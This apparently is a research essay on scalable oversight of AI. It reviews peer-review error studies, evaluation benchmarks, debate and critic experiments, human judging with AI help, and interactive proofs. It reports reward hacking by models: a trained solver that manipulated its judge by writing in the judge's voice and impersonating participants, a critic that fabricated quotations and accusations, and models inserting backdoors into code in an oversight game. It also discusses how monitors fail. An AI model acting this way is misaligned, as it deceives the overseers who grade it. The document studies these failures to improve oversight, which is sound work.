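Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998), in *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, sent reviewers for an emergency medicine journal an invented report of a migraine trial with 10 major and 13 minor deliberate errors. Of the 199 reviewers who gave a recommendation, 117 recommended rejecting the paper, 67 revising it and 15 accepting it. Those who rejected it found 39 per cent of the major errors on average, and those who accepted it found 17 per cent. About two-thirds of all the reviewers did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

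Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, ran a larger test with 607 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. Each test paper contained nine major errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Some reviewers received training after the first paper, but it had only small effects.

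An inspector can fail a paper without finding everything wrong with it. The reviewers in the migraine study found about a third of the major errors, but 59 per cent of them rejected the paper, and 92 per cent failed it if we count a request for revision as a fail. Neither study gave reviewers a comparable sound paper, so we don't know how often they would have failed good work and can't calculate D. We also can't tell whether they missed errors for lack of time or lack of competence, because reviewers usually fit this work around their own jobs. The small effect of training suggests that competence, at least, is hard to improve quickly.

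Adding reviewers helps less than it would if they found errors independently. Three independent reviewers who each found 29 per cent of the errors would together find 64 per cent. In the *British Medical Journal* papers, some errors were much easier to spot than others, so a second and third reviewer would often have reported the same ones as the first. For example, more than 60 per cent of the reviewers who rejected the papers noticed that the trials had assigned patients to treatments in a biased way.

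The planted errors were ordinary human ones. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to make mistakes unlike human ones, which reviewers may overlook even when the mistakes are simple. In their example, an AI researcher builds a test for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of a hidden goal, and saves it in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model under test can see the name. A reviewer is unlikely to check for this because human researchers are unlikely to do it.

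### Proofs, code and exam answers

Experts judge AI work most reliably when it has clear standards of correctness. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had human judges mark more than 5,000 AI-written proofs, mostly for competition problems. Two judges marking the same proof agreed in about 90 per cent of cases, and the best general-purpose model tested as a judge matched the human marks about 85 per cent of the time. Proofs at the edge of research are harder to judge than solutions to competition problems, which are short and which people know how to mark. Bowkis and colleagues list compelling but false proofs among the errors that current models make.

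Code is only partly easy to check, because a program can pass its tests and still be bad. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR asked maintainers of open-source projects to review AI-written changes that had passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half. They also rejected some human-written changes that their projects had accepted, and METR's estimate allows for that inconsistency. The maintainers caught problems that the tests missed, but there was no independent way to tell which of their rejections were correct.

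Exam questions seem even more clear-cut, but the people who write and check them need to know the answers. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of extremely difficult questions that academics wrote to test AI models. FutureHouse (2025), in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, used an AI literature search and checks by human experts to estimate that published research directly contradicted 29 per cent of the official answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions. When the benchmark's makers commissioned their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, experts disagreed with about 18 per cent of the answers.

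Those answers had already passed expert review. But reviewers did not have to verify a question's full reasoning if that would take more than five minutes, and FutureHouse found many of the problems by searching the literature. This looks like the shortage of time that Shlegeris describes. The wrong answers also mean that a model's score on such a benchmark partly measures whether its answers match the examiners' mistakes.

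### Research proposals

Deciding which research is worth doing is a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) introduces a benchmark that measures how well AI models predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

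To check whether the scores were meaningful, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair. The table shows how often the researchers agreed on which of two proposals for the same question was better. If they had guessed, they would have agreed about 50 per cent of the time.

| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
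|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not generally raise agreement. It seems to have helped only when researchers ended up strongly confident, which happened in fewer than one in five comparisons. When Baig and colleagues also required a gap of at least two points between the scores, agreement rose to 83 per cent, but on only about 19 comparisons. They therefore added pairs of proposals written for different questions and limited how often any proposal could appear, which gave them 92 pairs involving 50 proposals.

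Baig and colleagues estimate expert agreement on these 92 pairs at 77 per cent. Often no single researcher outside the original discussion had scored both proposals, so they drew one score for each proposal from the other pair of researchers and compared the two. On the 50 pairs that allowed a direct comparison, agreement was 83 per cent. Both figures cover pairs selected because a researcher found them clear. The 53 per cent figure is probably a better guide for an inspector who has to judge whatever a random check selects.

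How much of the disagreement would more time remove? The researchers had about six minutes per proposal alone and four more for discussion. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and classified the causes:

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems will behave | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
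| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposals answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Slower reading would presumably fix the misreadings and some of the confusion, and a literature search would fix the missing knowledge. These fixes would cover about a third of the cases. Rereading probably wouldn't remove the two largest causes, which together account for 44 per cent. An experiment might settle some of those cases, but when one researcher cares more about novelty than another, there is no mistake to correct.

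The AI models did worse than the researchers. In the August results they scored from about 41 to 60 per cent, and only the best, Claude Fable 5, did better than guessing could easily explain. It scored 48 per cent with little reasoning and 60 per cent with the most. A score on 92 pairs has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the ranking of the models means little. But Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance, so strength on those tests evidently did not make them good at predicting what safety researchers like.

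The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the researchers could discuss the proposals and the models judged alone. The low scores also arose at least partly because the models focused on how well a proposal answered the question, although the instructions told them and the researchers not to. Fable 5 was right on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs written for different questions, which implies only about a quarter of the 18 written for the same question. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points on average. An inspector with a consistent wrong preference has a negative D, so a system in training could learn to exploit that preference.

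### Agreement is not accuracy

A researcher's agreement with his colleagues can understate or overstate how good he is. Suppose there is a better proposal in every pair, and each researcher independently picks it with probability a. Two researchers then agree if both are right or both are wrong, with probability

a² + (1 − a)².

Agreement of 53 per cent corresponds to an a of 0.62, and 77 per cent to 0.87. If we treat picking the better proposal as failing the worse one, D is 2a − 1, or about 0.24 and 0.73. So the researchers may have had some ability to judge the proposals even on their first attempt, and a lot on the selected pairs.

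This calculation holds only if their mistakes are independent. Ten researchers who learned the field from the same papers will share some of their mistakes, which makes them agree more often without making them more accurate. At the extreme, they could agree every time and always be wrong, much as physicists once broadly agreed that the aether existed.

For the same reason, TASTE cannot show that a model has surpassed the experts. Suppose that the labels are right 87 per cent of the time. A model with perfect judgement would score 87 per cent, because the benchmark would mark it wrong wherever the labels are wrong, while a model that imitated the labellers, mistakes included, would score 100 per cent. A developer who selected models by their scores would pick the imitator, even if he wanted an evaluator that could correct his experts. The benchmark is still reasonable to use today, because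 the models are below the researchers and agreeing with them more often is likely to be an improvement.

### Stricter inspectors

An inspector who lets too much bad work through can be told to be stricter. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this on 12 AI evaluators in *SoundnessBench*. They took papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, between 2022 and 2026, and had an AI model extract each paper's hypothesis and planned experiments without the results. The evaluators had to decide whether the experiments could test the hypothesis. Ho and colleagues used the conference reviewers' soundness scores as the right answers. They kept only papers whose reviewers largely agreed and gave clearly high or clearly low scores, which left 641 sound proposals and 458 unsound ones.

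With ordinary instructions, the evaluators approved 91.8 per cent of the sound proposals, but also 74.0 per cent of the unsound ones. Ho and colleagues then told them to assume a proposal was unsound unless it was clearly strong. Approvals fell to 19.9 per cent of the unsound proposals, but also to 36.2 per cent of the sound ones. The table restates these results as hit rates and false alarms.

| Evaluator | Instructions | Unsound proposals rejected (h) | Sound proposals rejected (f) | D |
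|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 | ordinary | 26.0% | 8.2% | 0.18 |
| Average of 12 | strict | 80.1% | 63.8% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | ordinary | 64.6% | 25.4% | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | strict | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | ordinary | 28.2% | 2.8% | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | strict | 72.2% | 33.6% | 0.39 |

On average, the strict instructions tripled the hit rate and slightly lowered D. In the firm model, employees would have no more reason to work than before, and honest ones would lose their pay far more often. But the effect varied widely between evaluators. Strictness improved Claude Opus 4.6 considerably but made GPT-5.4 act like an inspector who rejects everything. Ho and colleagues could tell these outcomes apart because they had the reviewers' scores. A developer without such labels would see only that both evaluators rejected more.

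Searching the literature did not solve the problem either. Ho and colleagues tested ScholarEval, an evaluator that looks up earlier research before it scores a proposal. At its strictest setting, it rejected about 34 per cent of unsound proposals and 27 per cent of sound ones, so its D was less than 0.1.

Inattention alone does not explain the evaluators' mistakes. When Ho and colleagues replaced the datasets and measures in 100 sound proposals with ones from an unrelated field, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77 per cent to 1 per cent. Yet it had approved about 35 per cent of the proposals with real, subtler flaws. A test that relies on glaring planted errors can therefore greatly overstate an inspector's ability, and the same may be true of tests of human reviewers.

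SoundnessBench also contains some evidence about human inspectors. Twelve machine-learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals, one researcher per proposal, with the same information as the AI evaluators. Ho and colleagues used these judgements as a second set of labels and did not score them, but the numbers can be worked out from their published rates. The researchers rejected 191 of the 208 proposals that the conference reviewers had marked as unsound, and 50 of the 119 marked as sound. If the reviewers were right, the researchers had a hit rate of 0.92, a false-alarm rate of 0.42 and a D of 0.50. On the same proposals and labels, the AI evaluators averaged a D of 0.18 with ordinary instructions, and the best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached about 0.38.

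Some of the researchers' apparent false alarms may not be mistakes, because the conference reviewers had seen results that the researchers had not. But the D of 0.50 was measured on proposals with unusually clear scores, and middling ones would have been harder to judge. Most of these proposals also came from human authors who could not practise on the twelve researchers, whereas an AI system trained on their verdicts would have thousands of chances to learn what they let through.

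## Can AI assistance make the inspector competent?

An expert who would miss a flaw on his own may still recognise it once an AI assistant points it out. In the recursive scheme that Leike and colleagues proposed, the human uses each AI system he already trusts to help him evaluate the next one, so the first and weakest system is the only one he needs to be able to evaluate on his own.

### Trusting one system at a time

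The argument works like mathematical induction, which proves a statement for every whole number by proving it for the first and showing that it carries over from each number to the next. The first case is A₁, a system that does tasks the human can judge unaided, and A₂, A₃ and so on follow. Leike and colleagues argue that every system in the chain will do what the user intends if training on good verdicts produces such systems and errors stay bounded from step to step. They do not claim to have shown that either condition holds.

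Each step also requires that helping to judge a task be easier than doing it. For a system that writes research papers, Leike and colleagues imagine an assistant that reviews whether the experiments were sound, as they point out peer reviewers routinely do. But routine reviewing is not necessarily reliable, since medical reviewers found only about a third of the major errors in test papers.

The human also has to divide the judgement into parts that together cover everything he cares about, because training may push the new system in any direction on an aspect he leaves out. An experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) suggests how easily an aspect can be left out. A model split questions into subtasks and passed those it was unsure about to people. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts but did not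 rise on three tests of spotting deception, probably because the subtasks covered what a conversation was about but not whether anyone in it was being deceptive.

Finally, the assistant has to be honest and notice flaws that the human misses. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) adds that the human needs a way to look inside both the reward model and the system it trains, in case either is deceptive.

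The argument becomes circular if the assistant shares the faults of the system it helps to judge. Leike and colleagues suggest that the systems might share parameters or even be copies of one another. Suppose A₁ and A₂ have the same blind spot. A₁ finds nothing wrong with the bad work A₂ produces because of it, and the human takes this as evidence that the work is good and uses A₂ to judge A₃. Every system can pass inspection this way without anyone in the chain being able to see the flaw, and adding steps doesn't help if the added systems have the same blind spot. Real-world results, which Leike and colleagues mention as a possible source of feedback, could expose the flaw, but they may arrive too late if a bad system can do serious damage.

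Even without shared faults, the chances of failure add up along the chain. In the model by Engels, every step has to succeed, and an overseer rated R points above its opponent in a particular oversight game succeeds with probability

1/(1 + 10^(−R/400)).

Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game over an opponent of equal general ability, and that ratings in the game rise point for point with general ability. The developer wants to oversee a system 800 points more able than his trusted model. If the trusted model oversees it in a single step, it is 400 points short and succeeds 9 per cent of the time. With four steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 76 per cent of the time and all four succeed 33 per cent. Without the initial advantage, using four steps instead of one reduces the chance of success from 1 per cent to 0.3 per cent. Small steps therefore help only if oversight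 is easier than evasion when both sides are equally able.

Engels found that the effect of general ability varies between games. In the game involving backdoors in code, it helped the models that inserted backdoors more than the models that looked for them. The 51.7 per cent success rate for debate is only slightly above the 50 per cent that a judge would get by tossing a coin. The study ran each game as a single step, so it does not show how errors would spread in a real chain.

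### What a critic adds

The simplest assistant is a critic, which reads the work and names a specific flaw if it finds one. The inspector then checks that claim instead of searching the whole work, and fails the work if the claim is true. This raises his hit rate, because the critic finds flaws he would have missed, and barely changes his false-alarm rate, provided he can recognise an invented flaw.

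Let h₀ and f₀ be the inspector's rates without help. Among the work he would otherwise pass, the critic points out a real flaw in a share c of the bad pieces and alleges a false one in a share i of the good pieces. The inspector accepts a true allegation with probability v and a false one with probability e. With the critic's help, his rates are

h = h₀ + (1 − h₀)cv and f = f₀ + (1 − f₀)ie.

The table gives an invented example with h₀ = 0.4, f₀ = 0.1, c = 0.7 and i = 0.3. An inspector who checks the allegations accepts 90 per cent of the true ones and 10 per cent of the false ones.

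| Arrangement | Hit rate (h) | False-alarm rate (f) | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| The inspector checks each allegation | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| The inspector believes every allegation | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| The inspector checks, but the critic misses whatever he misses | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

An inspector who believes all of the critic's allegations has the highest hit rate but a much lower D than one who checks them. A critic that misses the same flaws as the inspector leaves him slightly worse off than having no critic, because he still accepts a few of its false allegations.

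In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and criticize each other's case, and a judge, either a human or a weaker model, decides between them. Proponents hope that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. Apart from mathematical work on what debate can guarantee, most of the evidence comes from comparing it with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer unopposed.

Early experiments suggested that the benefit of AI assistance depends on what the judge lacks. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) found that debate helped both human and AI judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) found weaker and less consistent benefits when the judge saw the same material as the debaters. The judges in the first study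 lacked information that a debater could quote to them, like a tax auditor without the bank records. An expert who has the whole proof but cannot follow it needs a different kind of help.

### Which judges benefit from a critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested judges that could see everything. A strong model solved a problem and argued for its solution, and a second copy of that model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles about patterns in grids, all with answers the researchers could check automatically.

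They measured judges by macro-F1, which is the average of two F1 scores, one for correct solutions and one for incorrect ones. Each F1 score combines the share of such solutions that the judge identified with the share of its identifications that were right. A judge who approves everything scores badly, even if most solutions are correct.

| Debater and judge | Task | Problems each solved alone | Change in judge's macro-F1, debate against consultancy |
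|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | logic | 60.5% and 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | logic | 62.5% and 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | code | 73.7% and 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | code | 67.7% and 59.0% | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | code | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

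The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 percentage points when the judge received simpler instructions. In the three pairings that improved, judges approved 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points fewer of the incorrect solutions and rejected about as many of the correct ones as before. D therefore rose by roughly 0.07 to 0.10, almost entirely because the hit rate rose.

Elasky and colleagues found that two conditions separated these pairings from the other two. One was that the critic could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones better than the judge could from the solution alone. In the pairings that did not improve, the critic's advantage was about zero. Every debater was better at judging solutions than at producing them, even in the pairings where debate failed, so it isn't enough that judging is easier than doing.

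The other condition was that the judge checked the critic's claims. Elasky and colleagues examined transcripts of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem itself. In the successful pairings, it did so in at least 78 per cent of these transcripts, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67 to 82 per cent without a critic but only 16 to 31 per cent with one. With a critic, it had begun to summarise the critic's claims as if they were testimony.

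Because both conditions failed in the same two pairings, the experiment can't show which mattered more. There were only five pairings, and the successful ones were also the most capable. For these reasons, Elasky and colleagues present the conditions as a hypothesis. A developer could still test both conditions with little effort before relying on a critic.

A long argument was unnecessary. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. On code, the only task type where the researchers tried this, adding a second consultant that defended a solution without testing it did not help as much as adding the critic.

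The judges who benefited ended up within 3 points of the critic's own score. So a weak judge can use a strong critic's competence, but it doesn't seem to add much of its own. Someone still has to establish that the critic is competent, which is the inspector's original problem. These experiments used an answer key to do that. Research proposals have no answer key, and the critic may be no better than the judge at assessing them. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked leading models to choose between two proposals that differed by a single planted flaw. The models missed many of the flaws and favoured specific, conventional detail even when that detail contained the flaw.

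### When the critic learns to win

Those critics had no training for the role, and training can make a critic more persuasive without making it more accurate. A critic that is rewarded whenever the judge rejects the work gains as much from inventing a flaw that the judge believes as from finding a real one.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model's verdicts as the only measure of success. A version trained without a critic learned to manipulate the judge, for instance by inserting comments in the judge's own voice. Nearly a third of the way through training, it was impersonating other participants in about 90 per cent of its solutions. Its approval rate kept rising while its accuracy fell, as in the worked example of persuasive errors.

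With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The model's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent when the researchers trained on the true answers. The peak was only slightly higher with a critic, but accuracy also stayed near it, which helps a developer who has no answer key and cannot tell when to stop training.

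These benefits depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. Without the limit, the critic wrote more and more and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. The limit prevented this but also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by cutting its reasoning, the critic fabricated quotations and accusations even within the limit, and the judge was easily swayed. Instructing the critic to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because its reward favoured objections.

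A second round, in which the solver could answer the critic, helped the weakened judge, so rebuttals may be more useful in training than Elasky and colleagues found them to be for single verdicts. But the inspectors in both experiments were models, and the tasks had definite answers.

### Human judges with AI help

In an encouraging early experiment in 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could consult an unreliable chatbot answered difficult questions substantially better than either the chatbot alone or people without it. Later experiments used stronger models and looked more closely at where the improvement came from.

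Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read the arguments and then chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sides of every debate. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3 per cent before, 48.8 per cent after).

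The starting figures are low because the researchers ensured that about half of the participants began with a false belief about the topic. The improvement from debate is statistically significant, but with roughly 90 judges, a final accuracy of 57.6 per cent is hard to distinguish from chance. Groups did somewhat better. When the researchers combined individual verdicts, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further.

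In the same study, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 as a judge from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, but the fall was not statistically significant. Both models already knew most of the answers, so they had less to gain than the human judges did.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, ran a larger study of work closer to what a human overseer of AI would do. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 cases, which included unsafe plans, deceptive behaviour and factual questions. Some people worked alone. Others saw three possible answers from Claude Sonnet, each with a reason, or worked through subtasks that Gemini had partly filled in. The table shows how often the majority of three people was right.

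| Cases | Without help | With three suggested answers | With shared subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Cases that Sonnet got wrong on its own | 36.7% | 20.6% | not compared |
| Cases that Gemini got wrong on its own | 36.2% | not compared | 21.8% |
| Detailed unsafe plans | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

AI help barely changed overall accuracy, but it made people much less likely to be right when the model was wrong. The last row is a hit rate because it measures how often people rejected unsafe plans, and it fell with both kinds of help. People also approved more of the safe plans, so their false-alarm rate fell too. They seem to have become more trusting in general rather than better at telling safe plans from unsafe ones.

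This is a serious loss because people and models make different mistakes. A person's errors correlated with a model's at 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. If someone could always tell whether to believe the unaided people or Sonnet, accuracy would be 78.0 per cent, compared with 65.3 per cent for Sonnet alone. But Shi and colleagues could not find a reliable way to choose. They tried 260 combinations of data, confidence measures and sources, and even the best rule for each was on average 0.3 points worse than always using the better source.

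The comparisons between people with and without help are observational, so other differences may explain part of the gap. The raters were online workers, not experts in AI safety. An expert might be more willing to overrule a model, but might also have more reason to defer to it if its judgments were usually more accurate than the expert's.

### More confident or more accurate?

These results support the objection that AI assistance may only make an inspector feel competent. If he becomes more confident without being right more often, his employer may rely more on his verdicts. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people became more confident after consultancy but no more accurate.

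*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separates the effect of an AI system's answer from that of its explanation. Participants were right 37.0 per cent of the time on their own and 49.8 per cent after seeing the answer of a system whose usual accuracy was about 76 per cent. Adding explanations increased their confidence but not their accuracy.

AI assistance can make an inspector quite accurate and still leave them with almost no power to catch the model's mistakes. Xu and colleagues showed people a model's two most likely answers on questions where it was least sure. Their accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, slightly above the model's own 37.7 per cent. But it rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by only 5.3 points, not a significant change, on those it got wrong. People had mostly learned to copy the model's correct suggestions.

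One reply is that assistance should supply evidence and leave the verdict to the person. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this on 1,918 factual statements written by Gemini. A trained AI fact-checker was right 87.7 per cent of the time and the majority vote of human raters 80.6 per cent. But on the 280 statements where the fact-checker was least confident, the raters were right 71.3 per cent of the time and the fact-checker 60.5 per cent. Giving the raters only those statements raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

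They then gave people different kinds of help on these cases. When people saw the fact-checker's verdict, reasoning and confidence, they relied too much on the fact-checker. When they saw only its search results and selected quotations, they did better where the fact-checker was right and no worse where it was wrong. Overall accuracy reached 91.3 per cent. This is the best evidence here that assistance can make people better inspectors, although the truth in this task is usually available online.

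The objection is also weaker for debate than for one-sided advice. When Carro and colleagues pooled individual verdicts after debates, 61.3 per cent were right overall, compared with 75.0 per cent of those given with a self-rated confidence of 85 or more out of 100. Only about a quarter of the verdicts met that threshold, but a developer could act on those and look for other ways to settle the rest.

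Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them any advice. This would at least record their independent view, but it might also make them harder to correct. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each extra point of initial confidence was associated with 42 per cent lower odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer, and the people who kept their answer were not necessarily right.

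All of these arrangements need to be rechecked over time. As Jain and colleagues' raters gained practice, even the search results and quotations stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help made their judgments worse. An inspector who benefits from an assistant at first may later do better without it.

Evidence works well in fact-checking because a person can read a quotation and see whether it supports the statement. Elasky and colleagues hope critics could break a fuzzy judgement, such as whether an experiment is well designed, into smaller claims that a judge can check, but they did not test this.

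## Do random checks work if the inspector can judge only small steps?

Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied how a weak checker can test the claims of a much more powerful system by looking only at small pieces. If their results carried over to AI oversight, an inspector could check work that he did not understand as a whole. He would only need to judge single steps of an argument or small parts of the work correctly, and he could choose them at random.

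### Convincing an inspector who cannot see the difference

In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a claim is true by answering the verifier's questions. The verifier should accept true claims and, whatever the prover says, almost always reject false ones.

In a well-known illustration, a colour-blind inspector has two balls that look identical to him, and a prover claims that one is red and the other green. The inspector puts the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, the prover can always tell. If the balls are identical, she can only guess, and the chance of 20 correct guesses in a row is about one in a million. The inspector can check her answers without seeing the colours because he only has to remember whether he swapped the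 balls. Mahran objected that an inspector must give the same verdict to two cases that look the same to him, but here the prover's answers make the two cases look different.

The method fails if the prover knows about the swap in advance, just as random supervision fails if employees can predict the checks.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) describe two results on what random checks can verify in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. Shamir proved in 1992 that a fast verifier can check any computation that fits in a reasonable amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long to run. In a probabilistically checkable proof, the prover writes the whole proof in a special code and the verifier reads only a few random places. For any problem whose solutions are quick to check, reading three random bits gives the verifier a real chance of exposing a false proof, and he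 can repeat the test to raise that chance as high as he wants.

### Fifty-nine checks of a thousand steps

Ordinary arguments are harder to test this way. Suppose an AI system writes an argument of 1,000 steps, and an inspector who can judge any single step checks 59 of them at random. If 5 per cent of the steps are flawed, he has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁹) of finding at least one flaw. If only one step is flawed, his chance of finding it is about 6 per cent. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, he would have to check 950 of the 1,000 steps.

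False alarms also add up. An inspector who wrongly fails only 1 per cent of sound steps is very good by the standards of the experts described earlier. But a sound argument would pass all 59 of his checks only 55 per cent of the time, and all of 950 checks less than once in 10,000 attempts.

In the table, the 59 checks together count as one inspection of the whole argument. The inspector recognises every flaw he looks at and wrongly fails 1 per cent of sound steps.

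| Flawed steps in a bad argument | Inspector rejects the argument after | Bad arguments rejected (h) | Sound arguments rejected (f) | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 1,000 | one failed step | 97.3% | 44.7% | 0.53 |
| 50 of 1,000 | two failed steps | 87.3% | 11.8% | 0.76 |
| 1 of 1,000 | one failed step | 47.9% | 44.7% | 0.03 |
| 1 of 1,000 | two failed steps | 13.7% | 11.8% | 0.02 |

Allowing one failed step helps when flaws are common, but no such allowance helps when there is only one flaw. In the firm model, a D of 0.03 would require a wage about 30 times as high as a perfect inspector would, even though this inspector judges each individual step almost perfectly. Random local checks are therefore useful for work that goes wrong only when many parts of it are wrong. This may be true of a survey of 1,000 studies, but a single wrong step can invalidate a mathematical proof.

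### How an encoding spreads a single flaw

Probabilistically checkable proofs avoid this problem by making a single flaw show up in many places. Suppose someone supplies a list of 1,000 numbers, one of which is wrong, and an inspector can easily work out what any group of them should add up to. If he checks one number at random, he finds the error one time in 1,000. If he instead adds up a random group, tossing a coin to decide whether to include each number, the group contains the wrong number half the time, and its sum is then wrong. Five such sums have a 97 per cent chance of exposing the error.

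Freivalds' method checks a claimed product of two matrices (tables of numbers) by testing random combinations of its entries. In a probabilistically checkable proof, the prover has to write down the results of many such combinations in advance, so an error in the original proof affects a large share of the encoded one. Further checks catch a prover who writes down results that don't fit together.

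This works because exact rules determine whether a step is valid, and arithmetic can represent those rules. We cannot check whether a contract is fair by doing arithmetic on its clauses. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out that the main theorems are false for computations that consult a "black box", a source of answers whose inner workings the verifier cannot examine, and human judgement is such a source.

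*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites a proof that no interactive proof can work for all computations of this kind. If the result depends on every answer and the answers follow no pattern, the verifier has to check them all, much like an inspector looking for one flaw among 1,000 steps.

They show that a single prover is enough in two special cases. In one, the answers have a strong mathematical structure. In the other, the result stays the same even if a small share of the answers change, so the verifier can rely on spot checks. In their most efficient protocol for this second case, the number of human judgements depends on that share, not on the length of the computation. The protocol also requires the prover to show that it asked the human the right questions, since it could otherwise substitute easier ones.

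Chen and colleagues argue that this kind of robustness is a natural requirement because people make mistakes, so a conclusion that changes with a few human answers isn't very meaningful. They suggest achieving it by rephrasing questions or taking a majority vote among several people, though a vote doesn't remove mistakes that everyone shares.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

The classical verifier is a computer program that performs every check correctly. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, replace it with a person who questions a language model about a fixed claim and sometimes gets a check wrong. Anyone who wants to use their guarantees has to supply two bounds:

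- q, the highest probability that a correctly performed check passes a false claim, whatever the model answers;
- c, the lowest probability that the person performs a check correctly, whatever the model has said so far.

A false claim fails if the person performs the check correctly and the check exposes it. The probability that it passes is therefore at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

This is a worst case, in which every badly performed check lets the false claim through.

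The person starts with a score of 1 and divides it by q̄ after each passed check. He rejects the claim as soon as a check fails and accepts it when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk he is willing to take of accepting a false claim. For a risk of 5 per cent, the score has to reach 20. If the claim is false, each check multiplies the score by 1/q̄ with a probability of at most q̄ and otherwise reduces it to zero, so the score does not rise on average. A score that starts at 1, never becomes negative and does not rise on average has at most a one in 20 chance of reaching 20. This limit holds even if the model adapts its answers to everything the person has asked.

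The guarantee for true claims also depends on how reliably the model answers. If an honest model answers each question adequately with a probability of at least a, a true claim passes each check with a probability of at least ac. The probability that the claim is accepted is at least ac raised to the power of the number of checks needed. More checks protect against false claims but give a true claim more chances to fail.

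The next table applies these formulas with δ = 5 per cent, c = 0.99 and a model that always answers adequately.

| Claim | Chance that a correct check exposes it if false | Passed checks needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting it if true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A matrix product, checked by Freivalds' method | 1 in 2 | 5 | 95% |
| An argument that is wrong only if 5% of its steps are | 1 in 20 | 60 | 55% |
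| A schedule that must meet 100 requirements | 1 in 100 | 302 | 5% |
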